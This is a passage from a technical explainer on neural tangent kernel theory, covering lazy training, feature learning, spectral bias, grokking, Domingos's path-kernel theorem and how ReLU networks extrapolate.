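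A network with random weights computes a nonzero function f₀ before training, which adds the term f₀(x) − k(x)ᵀK⁻¹u₀ to the final prediction, where u₀ lists the starting outputs on the training inputs. This term is zero at the training inputs but random elsewhere, so two networks with different random starts agree on the training data but can disagree on new inputs. Averaging the predictions over many random starts gives the kernel regression formula. A mirrored start also removes the term by pairing identical neurons with opposite signs so that their outputs cancel, as in *On Generalization in Bilevel Least Squares with Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026).

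The final prediction is also the minimum-norm exact fit. In Lee's linear approximation, training is linear regression with the starting gradients ∇f(x; θ₀) as features and the parameter change ω = θ − θ₀ as coefficients. As in ordinary linear regression, gradient descent that starts with coefficients of zero finds the exact fit with the smallest norm, which here is the one that moves the parameters the least. If the network's output also starts at zero, this change is

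ω = Σᵢ αᵢ ∇f(xᵢ; θ₀)

where α = K⁻¹y, the same weights as in kernel regression.

The result also holds for functions. The norm of a function in the kernel's function space is the length of the smallest parameter change that produces it. The final prediction has squared norm yᵀK⁻¹y, the lowest of any function in that space that fits every training example exactly.

### An example with two training points

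Suppose there are two training inputs, each with a kernel value of 1 with itself and 0.9 with the other, and a network that starts at zero. Then

K = [1, 0.9; 0.9, 1]

Any pair of labels is the sum of a shared part and a difference. For example, (1, 0) is (0.5, 0.5) plus (0.5, −0.5). Multiplying by K scales the shared part by 1.9 and the difference by 0.1. The error in the shared part therefore shrinks as e^(−1.9t) and the error in the difference as e^(−0.1t), which is 19 times slower.

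This happens because raising the output at one input also raises the output at the other by 90% as much. The two effects reinforce each other when both outputs need to rise, but almost cancel when one needs to rise and the other to fall. With labels 1 and 0, the predictions at t = 2 are 0.58 and 0.40, so the network has learned the average label but barely distinguishes the two inputs. At t = 30, the predictions are 0.98 and 0.02.

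The table gives the prediction at the end of training for a new input that has a kernel value of 0.95 with both training inputs.

| Labels | Weights α | Squared norm | Prediction for the new input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.53 and 0.53 | 1.05 | 0.95 × 0.53 + 0.95 × 0.53 = 1 |
| 1 and −1 | 10 and −10 | 20 | 0.95 × 10 − 0.95 × 10 = 0 |

The network can fit opposite labels on similar inputs, but only with large weights of opposite sign, which make predictions sensitive to small differences in similarity. For example, a new input with kernel values of 0.98 and 0.85 would get 10 × 0.98 − 10 × 0.85 = 1.3, which is higher than either label. A kernel prediction is a weighted sum of the labels, but it can fall outside their range because some of the labels' weights can be negative, unlike those in a convex-hull average.

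### Fast and slow patterns

With more training points, the shared part and the difference become the eigenvectors of K, which are patterns of labels that K rescales without changing their shape. If vᵢ is an eigenvector of length 1 and λᵢ is its eigenvalue, the remaining error of a network that starts at zero is

y − u(t) = Σᵢ e^(−λᵢt) (vᵢ·y) vᵢ

The network learns each pattern in the labels independently, at a speed set by the pattern's eigenvalue. An eigenfunction is such a pattern defined over all inputs, not only the training points. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning*, proved that sufficiently wide networks learn the NTK's eigenfunctions in this way.

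Jacot's team found that the kernel's three largest eigenvalues on 512 MNIST digits were 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The first eigenfunction was nearly constant, so a wide network would learn the average label about 42 times faster than the next-fastest pattern. When the team trained networks to learn only the second eigenfunction, the wider ones stayed closer to the predicted path.

Functions with large eigenvalues usually vary slowly, because a function that gives similar inputs similar outputs gets the same reinforcement as the shared part in the two-point example. The network therefore tends to learn slowly varying functions first, a tendency researchers call spectral bias.

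In *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies*, Basri, Jacobs and colleagues (2019) calculated how fast two-layer ReLU networks learn different frequencies when the inputs are spread evenly around a circle. The kernel's eigenfunctions are sine and cosine waves. The eigenvalue for a wave with k cycles around the circle falls roughly as 1/k², so doubling the frequency should quadruple the training time.

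They tested this by training networks on single waves until the error fell to 5% of its starting value. Training time grew as k^1.94 for both a two-layer network and a network with five hidden layers, and as k^2.11 for a residual network with ten. On the surface of a sphere, where the theory predicts roughly k³, the measured exponents were between 2.7 and 3.1. The exponent rises with the number of dimensions, so fine detail in high-dimensional data should take an extremely long time to learn in the kernel regime.

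In another demonstration, Basri's team trained a network on the sum of two waves with frequencies 4 and 14. The network fitted the lower-frequency wave after about 50 passes through the data and the whole function after about 22,000. That is about 440 times as many passes, whereas the k² rule predicts about 12 times as many, so this is better evidence for the order of learning than for its speed.

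The eigenvalues also connect spectral bias with benign overfitting. On a circle, the ReLU network's eigenvalues follow the same power law as those of the Laplace kernel in one dimension. By Mallinar's classification, a very wide ReLU network that fits noisy labels exactly should therefore be tempered rather than benign. Ordinary networks also behaved this way in Mallinar's experiments.

### Evidence for spectral bias in trained networks

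Researchers observed spectral bias in ordinary networks before deriving it from the NTK. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) trained a six-layer ReLU network with 256 neurons per layer on a sum of ten waves with frequencies from 5 to 50. The network learned the lower frequencies first, even when the highest-frequency wave had ten times the amplitude of the lowest.

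They then used two classes of MNIST digits and added a wave to the labels as noise. Low-frequency noise damaged performance on held-out digits. High-frequency noise hardly affected the best performance reached during training, because the network learned the true labels before it began to fit the noise. This helps explain why stopping training early can reduce the harm from wrong labels. Random labelling errors change abruptly from one example to the next, so much of their effect is at high frequencies, which the network fits last.

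Large image classifiers show a more complicated pattern. Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, added waves to the labels of CIFAR-10 images. Networks fitted slow waves almost immediately but did not fit sufficiently fast ones within 250 passes through the data. The researchers also blended pairs of images held back from training in small steps and measured how abruptly the network's output changed along the way. As training continued, the output became smoother between images of the same class and changed more sharply between images of different classes. This difference in smoothness was larger in more accurate networks.

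A good classifier is therefore smooth where the label stays the same and sharp where it changes. But these measurements follow straight lines through pixel space, so they show the function's behaviour inside the convex hull of the images, which may differ from its behaviour along the manifold.

A function can vary quickly along a manifold and slowly in the space around it. For example, if a path zigzags between left and right and each side has its own label, the label changes many times along the path, but a simple division between left and right predicts it perfectly. Consistent with this, Rahaman's team found that high frequencies along a manifold become easier to learn when the manifold has a more complex shape. Spectral bias therefore differs from the preference for smoothness along the manifold that Chollet's account of interpolation requires.

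The preference for low frequencies also depends on the network and its data. According to *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026), the bias appears across many architectures and datasets, but its strength depends crucially on the nonlinear function, and the kinks in ReLU weaken it. *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (2026) argues that networks favour the main directions of variation in their data, whatever the frequency. In its example, the features are centred on a higher frequency, so the network learns waves near that frequency before slower ones.

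Spectral bias gives some support to Chollet's claim that smooth functions are better suited to perception than to exact rules (step 6). An extreme example is the rule for whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, since changing any single bit reverses the answer. A kernel that scores strings that differ by one bit as similar will learn this rule slowly and need large weights of opposite sign to fit it. But the difficulty depends on how well the kernel matches the rule, so a different representation of the input could make the same rule easy to learn.

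### Why gradient descent reaches zero training error

Zhang's experiments had shown that networks could fit even random labels, but theorists could not explain why gradient descent found such fits. The loss is not a convex function of the parameters. Its surface has many saddle points and might have local minima, where the gradient is zero although the error is not. As a function of the network's predictions, on the other hand, the squared loss is a simple bowl with a single lowest point. The NTK connects the two descriptions:

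‖∇L‖² = (y − u)ᵀ K (y − u) ≥ λ_min ‖y − u‖²

Here L is half the total squared error and λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of K. As long as λ_min is positive, the gradient is nonzero wherever training error remains, so gradient descent cannot get stuck there.

The hard part is proving that λ_min stays positive throughout training. Du and colleagues proved it for the two-layer ReLU network in five steps.

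1. In the infinite-width limit, the smallest eigenvalue is some positive number λ₀, provided no two training inputs are parallel. Most real datasets meet this condition.
2. A sufficiently wide network starts with a smallest eigenvalue of at least ¾λ₀, with high probability.
3. While the smallest eigenvalue stays above ½λ₀, the squared training error falls at least as fast as e^(−λ₀t). The error disappears so quickly that no weight vector can move farther than √n ‖y − u₀‖/(√m λ₀).
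4. The smallest eigenvalue stays above ½λ₀ as long as every weight vector remains within a distance proportional to λ₀/n² of its starting point.
5. If m is large enough, the limit in step 3 is shorter than the distance allowed in step 4. The weights therefore never move far enough to break the condition, and the error falls to zero.

The proof requires a width of order n⁶/λ₀⁴. For 1,000 examples, n⁶ alone is 10¹⁸, far more than the width of any real network. Du's team believed a better proof could reduce the required width. In their experiments with 1,000 random inputs and labels, wider networks trained faster, their weights moved less and fewer of their neurons switched on or off, as the theory predicts.

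Zou, Cao and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent Optimizes Over-parameterized Deep ReLU Networks*, extended the convergence result to deep networks, a broad family of loss functions, and stochastic gradient descent, which uses a random sample of examples at each step. Results for transformers are less complete. *Training Infinitely Deep and Wide Transformers* (2026) proves convergence if the smallest eigenvalue stays well above zero. This condition is hard to guarantee before training, but researchers could check it during training.

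The guaranteed training speed is also much slower than the actual speed. *Label-NTK Alignments and A Tighter Convergence Bound in the NTK Regime* (2026) shows that bounds based on the smallest eigenvalue are nearly flat, while real training errors fall quickly. Such bounds use the speed of the slowest pattern for every set of labels. In the two-point example, they would give the speed for labels 1 and −1 even when both labels are 1. The paper gets a more realistic bound by measuring how well the labels match the fast patterns.

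These theorems explain why a very wide network can fit its training data exactly, but not why it predicts well elsewhere. Their conditions barely involve the labels, so they cover random labels as well as true ones. Basri and colleagues found an example in two-layer ReLU networks without bias terms, the constants that layers normally add. Such networks cannot represent waves with odd frequencies of 3 or more. With suitable output weights, one with 2,000 neurons still passed through all 51 training points from a wave of frequency 3. But it did so by combining waves of even frequency, and its predictions between the points were badly wrong. Adding bias terms removes the problem. A network can therefore fit its training data exactly and still predict badly, even close to that data, if its kernel does not suit the function.

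### What the theory assumes

The full equivalence between a trained network and kernel regression depends on several conditions:

- Width: the hidden layers must be very wide for the amount of data and the depth of the network. Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau (2019), in *Mean-field Behaviour of Neural Tangent Kernel for Deep Neural Networks*, proved that the kernel loses nearly all information about its inputs as depth grows. On MNIST, the linear approximation of a 300-layer network did no better than guessing, while the network itself learned the task when it had a suitable random start.
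- Initial scale: the starting weights must be large compared with the distance they move, which the factor of 1/√m ensures. If the factor were 1/m, each weight would have to move a distance that did not shrink with width, and the kernel would change.
- Small steps: Lee's theorem requires a step size below 2/(λ_min + λ_max), where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue. In the two-point example this limit is 1. Above about 1.05, the shared part of the prediction would overshoot its target by more at every step.
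- Squared loss: the closed-form prediction depends on it. Classifiers usually train with cross-entropy, a loss that keeps falling as the network becomes more confident in the correct class, so some outputs grow without limit. Lee and colleagues found that the linear approximation could become much worse late in such training.

*Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), a review of the field, credits the NTK with exact descriptions of training and proofs of convergence. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* objects that nothing happening inside the network during training can affect how its predictions evolve. The kernel is a measure of similarity that is fixed before training begins, so a wide network in this regime cannot learn from its data which photographs should count as similar.

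The NTK therefore fits only part of Chollet's argument. It supports the idea that networks predict by comparing new inputs with training examples. But Chollet also says that training uncrumples the data manifold layer by layer, and in the kernel regime the internal representation hardly changes. Networks used in practice often change their representations substantially during training, and the equivalence with a fixed kernel then no longer holds.

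## Networks that learn features, and the limits of the kernel account

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, used the term "lazy training" for the kernel regime, in which a network's parameters hardly move. They showed that this regime comes from the scale of the model and that great width is only one way to produce it, so a narrow network can be lazy and a very wide one need not be.

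### What makes training lazy

A gradient step lowers the loss and also changes the gradients that make up the NTK. Training is lazy if the loss falls a long way before the gradients change much. For squared loss, this happens when

κ = ‖y − f₀‖ · ‖D²f₀‖ / ‖Df₀‖²

is far below 1. Here y − f₀ is the starting error, and Df₀ and D²f₀ are the first and second derivatives of the model's output with respect to its parameters.

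A model with one parameter, w, and output α(w² − 1) is enough to show the effect. Training starts at w = 1, and the target output is 1. If α = 1, training moves w to 1.41, and the slope of the output with respect to w grows by 41%. If α = 100, w moves only to 1.005, and the slope grows by 0.5%. The second model's output is nearly linear in w over that range, even though the model is not a wide network. Its κ is 0.005, compared with 0.5 for the first.

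Larger starting weights have the same effect in a ReLU network whose output starts at zero. Chizat and colleagues trained a network of 50 hidden neurons on 1,000 examples with 100 input dimensions, labelled by a network of three neurons. Test error rose with the size of the starting weights until it levelled off at the error of the linear approximation. A two-dimensional version showed why. Neurons with small starting weights turned towards the three directions that determined the labels, while those with large starting weights barely moved, yet still fitted the training data almost perfectly.

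### Feature learning at infinite width

The factor of 1/√m in the NTK theorems, where m is the width, makes infinitely wide networks lazy. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, explain how a different scale avoids this. If the factor is 1/m and the step size grows in proportion to m, the change in each neuron's activity does not shrink as the layer gets wider.

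Yang and Hu then considered a family of scalings in which the multiplier on each layer, the spread of its starting weights and the step size all vary as powers of the width. Some choices make the outputs grow without bound as the width increases, and under others training does not change the network's function. They proved that every remaining choice leads either to feature learning or to training with a fixed kernel, but never both. The default settings of common software fall on the kernel side, because a stable step size must then shrink as 1/m. Yang and Hu's alternative, the maximal update parametrisation, lets every layer change as much as it can while training stays stable. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023), a later paper in the series, extends this either-or result to adaptive training methods such as Adam, with a broader notion of kernel.

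The theorem holds the number of training steps fixed as the width grows, so it does not imply that an ordinary finite-width network is a kernel machine. Yang and Hu point out that finite networks with default settings do learn features. But the theorem removes one argument for the kernel account, which is that networks must approach kernel regression as they get wider.

The difference matters most when someone trains a network on one task and reuses its features for another. In the NTK limit, training leaves the features as they were at random initialization, so training on the first task doesn't help a new output layer. Yang and Hu tested this with Word2Vec, a method that represents words as lists of numbers. The representations of American cities and states were essentially random in the NTK limit, but the two groups separated in the feature-learning limit. The feature-learning model also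 did better on word analogies than both the NTK and finite-width networks.

Some transfer between tasks is possible even in the kernel regime, because training on the first task changes the function from which training on the second starts. A critic made this point in the discussion of *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can't Learn Features*, a forum post based on Yang and Hu's work. The post's author agreed but replied that this helps only if a feature, such as an eye in a photograph, relates to the output in the same way in both tasks.

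### The accuracy gap on CIFAR-10

Chizat and colleagues compared ordinary training with lazy training on CIFAR-10. They widened two standard image networks and, for lazy training, multiplied the networks' outputs by ten million.

| Network | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet-18, ordinary training | 99.4% | 91.0% |
| Wide ResNet-18, lazy training | 55.0% | 56.7% |
| Wide VGG-11, ordinary training | 99.9% | 89.7% |
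| Wide VGG-11, lazy training | 61.0% | 61.7% |

These gaps of 28 and 34 percentage points overstate the weakness of kernels. The lazy networks did not fit their training data, because some patterns in the labels had eigenvalues so small that gradient descent would have needed far longer to learn them. Chizat's team also cites a method with random, untrained features that reached 84.2% accuracy.

Solving the kernel regression directly avoids the slow training. In *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, Arora, Du and colleagues (2019) did this for convolutional networks and reached 77.4% accuracy, about 6 points below the matching finite network trained without aids such as batch normalisation. *Enhanced Convolutional Neural Tangent Kernels* (2019) reached 89% using a related kernel, mirrored copies of the images and hand-designed preprocessing.

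The gap therefore depends on how much knowledge about images the researcher builds into the kernel. It also seems to grow as the task gets harder. A comment under the forum post cites a comparison of trained networks with regression using their starting kernels, where the gap was 0.5% on MNIST, 13% on CIFAR and 18% on part of ImageNet. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks*, report the common belief that feature learning explains the networks' advantage. They propose a simplified statistical model of feature learning but offer no guarantee for actual networks.

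### Finding the directions that matter

On artificial tasks, theorists can calculate how many examples each method needs. Suppose each input has d coordinates and the label is a polynomial of degree k. A kernel is rotation-invariant if its score for two inputs stays the same when both are rotated together. The NTK of a fully connected network is one example. Such a kernel cannot favour one direction over another, so it gives every rotated copy of a pattern the same eigenvalue. For d = 100 and k = 3, there are 171,600 independent patterns of exactly degree 3 on a sphere, and the kernel treats them all as equally likely.

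Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019), in *Linearized Two-Layers Neural Networks in High Dimension*, turned this into a lower bound. For inputs spread evenly over a sphere, kernel ridge regression with substantially fewer than d^k examples captures none of the label's degree-k part, whatever the ridge penalty. In this example, d^k is a million. *Kernel Methods and Multi-layer Perceptrons Learn Linear Models in High Dimensions* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion for independent inputs. When the number of examples grows in proportion to d, a large class of kernels does no better than a linear model, and the two make matching predictions throughout gradient descent.

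The bound applies even if the label depends on a single direction, such as a cubic function of one weighted sum of the inputs. A network can do much better on this problem if it finds the direction first. Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent*, proved that about

d²r + dr^k

examples are enough for a two-layer network when the label depends on r directions. For d = 100, k = 3 and r = 1, that is about 10,000, a hundredth of the kernel's requirement, although both figures leave out constant factors.

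Their proof assumes normally distributed inputs and an unusual training procedure, which first subtracts the best linear fit from the labels. It then trains the hidden layer with one very large gradient step and enough weight decay to erase the layer's starting weights. Finally, it draws new random constants for the hidden neurons and trains only the output layer, with a ridge penalty.

The single step works because it moves a neuron with weights w mainly in the direction Hw, where H is the matrix of the label's average second derivatives. If the label depends only on the direction u, then Hw points along u for every neuron. A random w overlaps with u by only about 1/√d, so the useful part of the step is about that size. The sampling noise is about √(d/n), which is smaller than the useful part once n exceeds d². The output layer then only has to fit a function of one variable.

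This argument fails if H is zero, as it is for some cubic functions. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020) studied harder cases of this kind in *Online Stochastic Gradient Descent on Non-Convex Losses from High-Dimensional Inference*. They trained a single neuron, using each example once. The neuron already had the right nonlinear function, so it only had to find the direction. For a function whose simplest component has degree k, where k is at least 3, this takes about d^(k−1) examples, a factor of d fewer than the kernel requires. Feature learning also can't help if the label depends on all the directions equally. A general cubic polynomial in 100 inputs has 176,851 coefficients, and no method can determine them all from 10,000 noisy labels.

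### Domingos's theorem

In spite of these differences, the computer scientist Pedro Domingos argued that every network trained by gradient descent is a kind of kernel machine. The theorem that Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, proved is short, and it applies at any width. It starts from the same training equation as the NTK,

df_t(x)/dt = Σᵢ Θ_t(x, xᵢ) eᵢ(t)

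where eᵢ(t) = yᵢ − f_t(xᵢ) is the remaining error on example i and Θ_t is the tangent kernel at time t, which may now change during training. Adding up the changes from the start of training to time T gives

f_T(x) = f₀(x) + Σᵢ ∫ Θ_t(x, xᵢ) eᵢ(t) dt

The path kernel P(x, xᵢ) = ∫ Θ_t(x, xᵢ) dt is the total similarity of two inputs over the whole course of training. Multiplying and dividing each term by it gives the theorem:

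f_T(x) = f₀(x) + Σᵢ aᵢ(x) P(x, xᵢ)

with aᵢ(x) = ∫ Θ_t(x, xᵢ) eᵢ(t) dt / P(x, xᵢ)

The weight aᵢ(x) is an average of the errors on example i during training, with the most emphasis on the moments when x and xᵢ were most similar. For other losses, the slope of the loss replaces the error. The proof assumes infinitely small steps.

Domingos concluded from this formula that a network stores its training examples in superposition and compares each new input with all of them, which would explain why accuracy falls as inputs move away from the training data. He also doubted that deep learning discovers new representations, since gradient descent only selects features from the gradients of a function that the designer chose in advance.

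The main objection is that the weights depend on x. In ordinary kernel regression, each training example has one fixed weight, which restricts the functions the method can produce. If the weights can vary with x, the equation can represent any function f. For any similarity score K that is never zero, setting aᵢ(x) = f(x)/(nK(x, xᵢ)) gives f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ(x)K(x, xᵢ) for all x. The equation's content therefore lies in where the weights and the kernel come from, not in its form. Domingos acknowledges the dependence in a remark after the proof, and shows that moving the errors into the kernel makes the weights constant. But that kernel depends on the label of one of its two inputs, so it no longer measures similarity in the usual sense.

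The path kernel also depends on the training data, because it depends on the path the parameters took during training. Gradient descent may only "select" features, as Domingos puts it, but it selects them from everything the architecture can express, including the representations other researchers call learned.

A kernel machine can also extrapolate beyond the neighbourhood of its training data. For a linear model, the path kernel is proportional to the ordinary product of the inputs. Trained on the two earlier examples (input 0 with output 0, and input 1 with output 1), a linear model without a constant term predicts 10 at input 10, while the Laplace kernel predicts almost zero. Domingos gives the similar example of a sine wave, whose peaks can be far apart as inputs but close together in gradient space.

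### Testing the path-kernel view

Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, extended the theorem to steps of finite size and to networks with several outputs. They then asked whether a network would find an exact algorithm if its architecture allowed one. The network's task was to fill in a shape, given its outline. A simple algorithm for this scans each row from left to right and counts the border pixels. A pixel is inside the shape if the count so far is odd.

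A U-Net, a common network for image-to-image tasks, was trained on 10,000 such shapes. Its output overlapped the correct shape by 99.8%, and it handled some intricate new outlines perfectly. On a more complicated one, the overlap fell to 51%, so it had not learned the rule.

The researchers also built a small network specifically for the one-dimensional version of the task, with strings of 128 bits. After training on strings with ten ones, this network had an error rate of only about one in ten million on strings with twenty. Small changes to its structure stopped it from converging to the rule. With more layers, its error was about 0.1% on strings with ten ones and 1% on strings with twenty.

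Domingos's formula cannot be the reason for the failures, because it describes the runs that found a rule as well as the runs that missed it. Courtois and colleagues interpret the failures as support for Domingos, but they also report a success with plain gradient descent. They trained a network on 1,024 strings of 64 bits, each with two ones, to decide whether the middle position lay between the ones. It then answered correctly for all 2,016 possible strings, although comparing strings by ordinary distance does not solve the task. With more than two ones, plain gradient descent gave worse results outside the training set, and switching to Adam fixed the problem.

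Practical training uses random batches of data and methods such as Adam, which the original theorem does not cover. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) proves versions of the theorem for these cases. These versions describe the network's average output over the random choice of batches, with a remainder that shrinks as the step size does. Momentum carries part of each step into the next, so earlier errors also contribute, with a weight that fades over time. Adam also rescales the directions in which the kernel measures similarity. The proofs require smooth networks, so they do not strictly apply to ReLU networks.

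Guo and colleagues' experiments show how much the kernel changes during training. They measured gradient similarity among 100 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. Before training, the similarities bore little relation to the classes. Afterwards, gradients were highly similar for images of the same class and barely similar for images of different classes. This change in the kernel is feature learning, and it is hard to reconcile with Domingos's doubts about learned representations.

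A network trained on the digits 0 to 4 separated those digits clearly in gradient space but left 5 to 9 mixed together. A network trained on all ten handwritten digits recognised seven of the printed digits fairly well and the other three poorly. Letters had uniformly low similarity to every digit. These results fit the claim that networks need training data similar to the test input, but they are weak evidence about reasoning, because nothing in the digits 0 to 4 determines what a 7 looks like.

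### Grokking

Modular addition is a better test of whether a network can go from memorised examples to an exact rule. It works like addition on a clock face, so on a clock with 113 hours, 50 + 80 = 17. Each number enters the network as a separate symbol, so the input contains no information that 50 is next to 51.

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers on part of the table for operations of this kind. In one run, on division with a 97-hour clock, a network fitted the half of the table it was trained on almost perfectly within 1,000 steps, but took nearly a million steps to do as well on the other half. They named this delayed generalisation grokking.

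Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out what such a network had learned. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 sums on a 113-hour clock and found the following algorithm in its weights:

1. Represent each number a as an angle, 2πka/113, by its cosine and sine. The network used five values of k, namely 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.
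2. Combine the angles for a and b with the standard formulas for the cosine and sine of a sum.
3. Score each possible answer c by adding up cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113) over the five values of k.

If the five terms have equal weight, the correct answer scores 5 and an answer off by one scores about −2. With k = 1 alone, the answer off by one would score 0.998 against a maximum of 1, so using several frequencies makes the correct answer stand out.

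The network itself changed less suddenly than its test accuracy did. It first memorised the training sums, then gradually built up the algorithm while its test accuracy stayed low. Test accuracy jumped only once weight decay, a penalty on large weights, had removed most of the memorised answers.

A fixed kernel does badly on this task because the training examples most similar to a new sum always have different answers from it. If each number is a separate symbol, two sums are similar only if they share a number in the same position, and changing the other number changes the answer, as with 50 + 80 and 50 + 81. *Why Do You Grok?* (Mohamadi, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves that a model which treats all the numbers alike cannot achieve a low error in the kernel regime unless it trains on a constant fraction of the whole table. Two-layer networks outside that regime can learn from substantially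 fewer sums.

This suggests an explanation of the delay. In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) propose that the network starts out lazy and fits the training data with its initial kernel, which does not suit the task. Its features keep changing slowly, and test error falls once they suit the task. The researchers worked this out for a two-layer network learning a polynomial, where grokking occurred without any weight decay. They could lengthen or shorten the delay by rescaling the network's output, as in Chizat's experiments. They also found supporting evidence in one-layer transformers and on MNIST. In Nanda's network, however, weight decay clearly mattered as well.

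Grokking is a counterexample to the strongest version of Chollet's step 6, in which training cannot find exact programs, because here gradient descent found one. The result fits Chollet's later concession that a continuous model can embed a discrete program, since the network turns addition into rotation around a circle. However, the training and test sums come from the same finite table, so this is in-distribution generalisation. The network has no symbol for a number above 112 and could not add modulo a larger number.

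### Kernel machines that learn features

Grokking does not require a neural network. A recursive feature machine, which Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024) describe in *Mechanism for Feature Learning in Neural Networks and Backpropagation-Free Machine Learning Models*, is a kernel method that learns its own measure of similarity. One version uses the kernel

K_M(x, z) = exp(−√((x − z)ᵀM(x − z)) / L)

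where L is a fixed length and the matrix M determines how much each direction counts towards the distance. The method repeats three steps:

1. Start with M as the identity matrix, which gives the ordinary Laplace kernel.
2. Fit the training data by kernel regression.
3. Replace M with the average of ∇f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ over the training inputs, where ∇f is now the gradient with respect to the input, and return to step 2.

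If the label depends on only one of 100 coordinates, the first fit will usually vary most along that coordinate. The new M then gives that coordinate more weight, so irrelevant differences between inputs affect the next fit less.

Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in Non-Neural Models*, applied this method to modular arithmetic. Test accuracy was near zero after the first fit and rose quickly to 100% after further rounds, even though training error was exactly zero throughout. Over the same rounds, M developed a repeating structure in which each row of a block is a shifted copy of the row above. This structure suits arithmetic on a clock, where only the difference between positions matters. The researchers also found it in neural networks trained on the same tasks. An ordinary kernel machine could also solve the task when they first transformed its inputs with a random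 matrix of this form.

A recursive feature machine still does kernel regression in its last round. It predicts by adding up weighted similarities to its training examples, and on this task its predictions follow an exact rule. The first round fails because its similarity measure is fixed in advance. Later success comes from learning that measure, while the prediction formula stays the same.

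## What trained networks predict outside their training data

The proofs of the theorems on double descent and benign overfitting rely on the assumption that test inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs. The theorems give no error rate for inputs from any other distribution, so they are not evidence that networks must fail outside their training data or that they will succeed there.

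Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, define the extrapolation error, which those theorems leave out. It is the expected loss over some distribution of inputs outside D, the region from which training inputs can come. From here on, extrapolation has this meaning. It is stricter than being outside the convex hull of the training data, since a new CIFAR-10 photograph is outside the hull of the training photographs but comes from the same distribution.

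### Two functions that agree on the training data

Training data alone cannot determine what happens outside D. In *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with sin(x) and its degree-9 Taylor polynomial,

x − x³/3! + x⁵/5! − x⁷/7! + x⁹/9!

Between −π and π, the sine and the polynomial differ by at most 0.007. At 3π, the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 796.

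Suppose someone has n observations from the training range, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ, and wants to know which of two functions produced them. Let ε be the root-mean-square difference between the functions on that range. Aguilar's team prove that no test can be right with probability greater than

Φ(√n ε / 2σ)

whichever function is the true one, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the sine and the polynomial, ε is about 0.0015. With 1,000 observations and σ = 0.1, the limit is 59%, compared with 50% for a coin flip. The limit also applies to cross-validation and to any held-out data from the same range. More data or less noise would separate these two functions, but infinitely many others agree with the sine even more closely on the training range and diverge from it elsewhere.

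A network with five hidden layers was trained on noise-free values of the sine function between −π and π. Its average error was 0.3% of the function's average size inside that range and 155.9% between π and 3π, where it did not follow the polynomial either. An otherwise identical network that received sin(x) and cos(x) as inputs instead of x had an error of 0.3% in both ranges. Its inputs always lie on the unit circle, and they are the same for x = 3π as for x = π, so the change of coordinates turns extrapolation into interpolation. But one of those inputs, sin(x), was already the answer, so the experiment shows that the representation matters but doesn't show that a network can find a suitable one.

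A good representation can also fail with the wrong model. Aguilar and colleagues trained models on noisy data from the function x² between x = 1 and x = 2, where it is hard to distinguish from 4^(x−1). Both functions equal 1 at x = 1 and 4 at x = 2, but at x = 10 they equal 100 and 262,144. Taking logarithms of the input and output turns x² into a straight line. Linear regression on these logarithms predicted x² between 2 and 10 with an error of 3.2%, while a neural network given the same logarithms had an error of 83.3%.

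### Straight lines outside the data

Since the data leave the choice open, a network's predictions elsewhere depend on its design and training. For ReLU networks in the kernel regime, Xu and colleagues worked out what those predictions are. The simplest case is a two-layer network without bias terms and with fixed output weights. Its neural tangent kernel Θ(x, z) is x·z times the share of neurons active on both x and z. Multiply x by a positive number c. The product x·z becomes c times as large. The share of active neurons stays the same, because whether w·x is positive depends only on the direction of x. So Θ(cx, z) = cΘ(x, z). Training the output weights as well adds a second term to the kernel, the average product of the neurons' outputs for x and z, but that term also becomes c times as large. If the network's output starts at zero, its final prediction is a weighted sum of kernel values,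 which gives

f(cx) = Σᵢ αᵢ Θ(cx, xᵢ) = c f(x)

Doubling the input doubles the output. The prediction is a straight line along any ray from the origin, though different rays can have different slopes.

Adding bias terms to the hidden neurons has the same effect as appending a 1 to every input. At distance t from the origin in direction v, the extended input is (tv, 1), which is at an angle of about 1/t to (v, 0). Only neurons whose switching boundary falls within that angle can still turn on or off farther out, and their share is proportional to 1/t. By the theorem, the slope along the ray approaches a constant, with an error of order 1/t. The constant depends on the direction and the training data.

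Any finite ReLU network eventually becomes linear along a ray, because it has a finite number of linear pieces. The theorem adds how quickly the network approaches linearity, and in experiments this happened almost immediately outside the training range. When Xu and colleagues fitted straight lines to predictions there, the lines explained more than 99% of the variation across various depths, widths and training settings. The theorem covers two-layer networks, and *Extrapolation and Spectral Bias of Neural Nets with Hadamard Product* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) extended the linear result to deeper ones.

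Suppose such a network learns x² from data between −1 and 1. At x = 1 the target has value 1 and slope 2. If the network continues along the tangent, its prediction at x = 3 is

1 + 2 × (3 − 1) = 5

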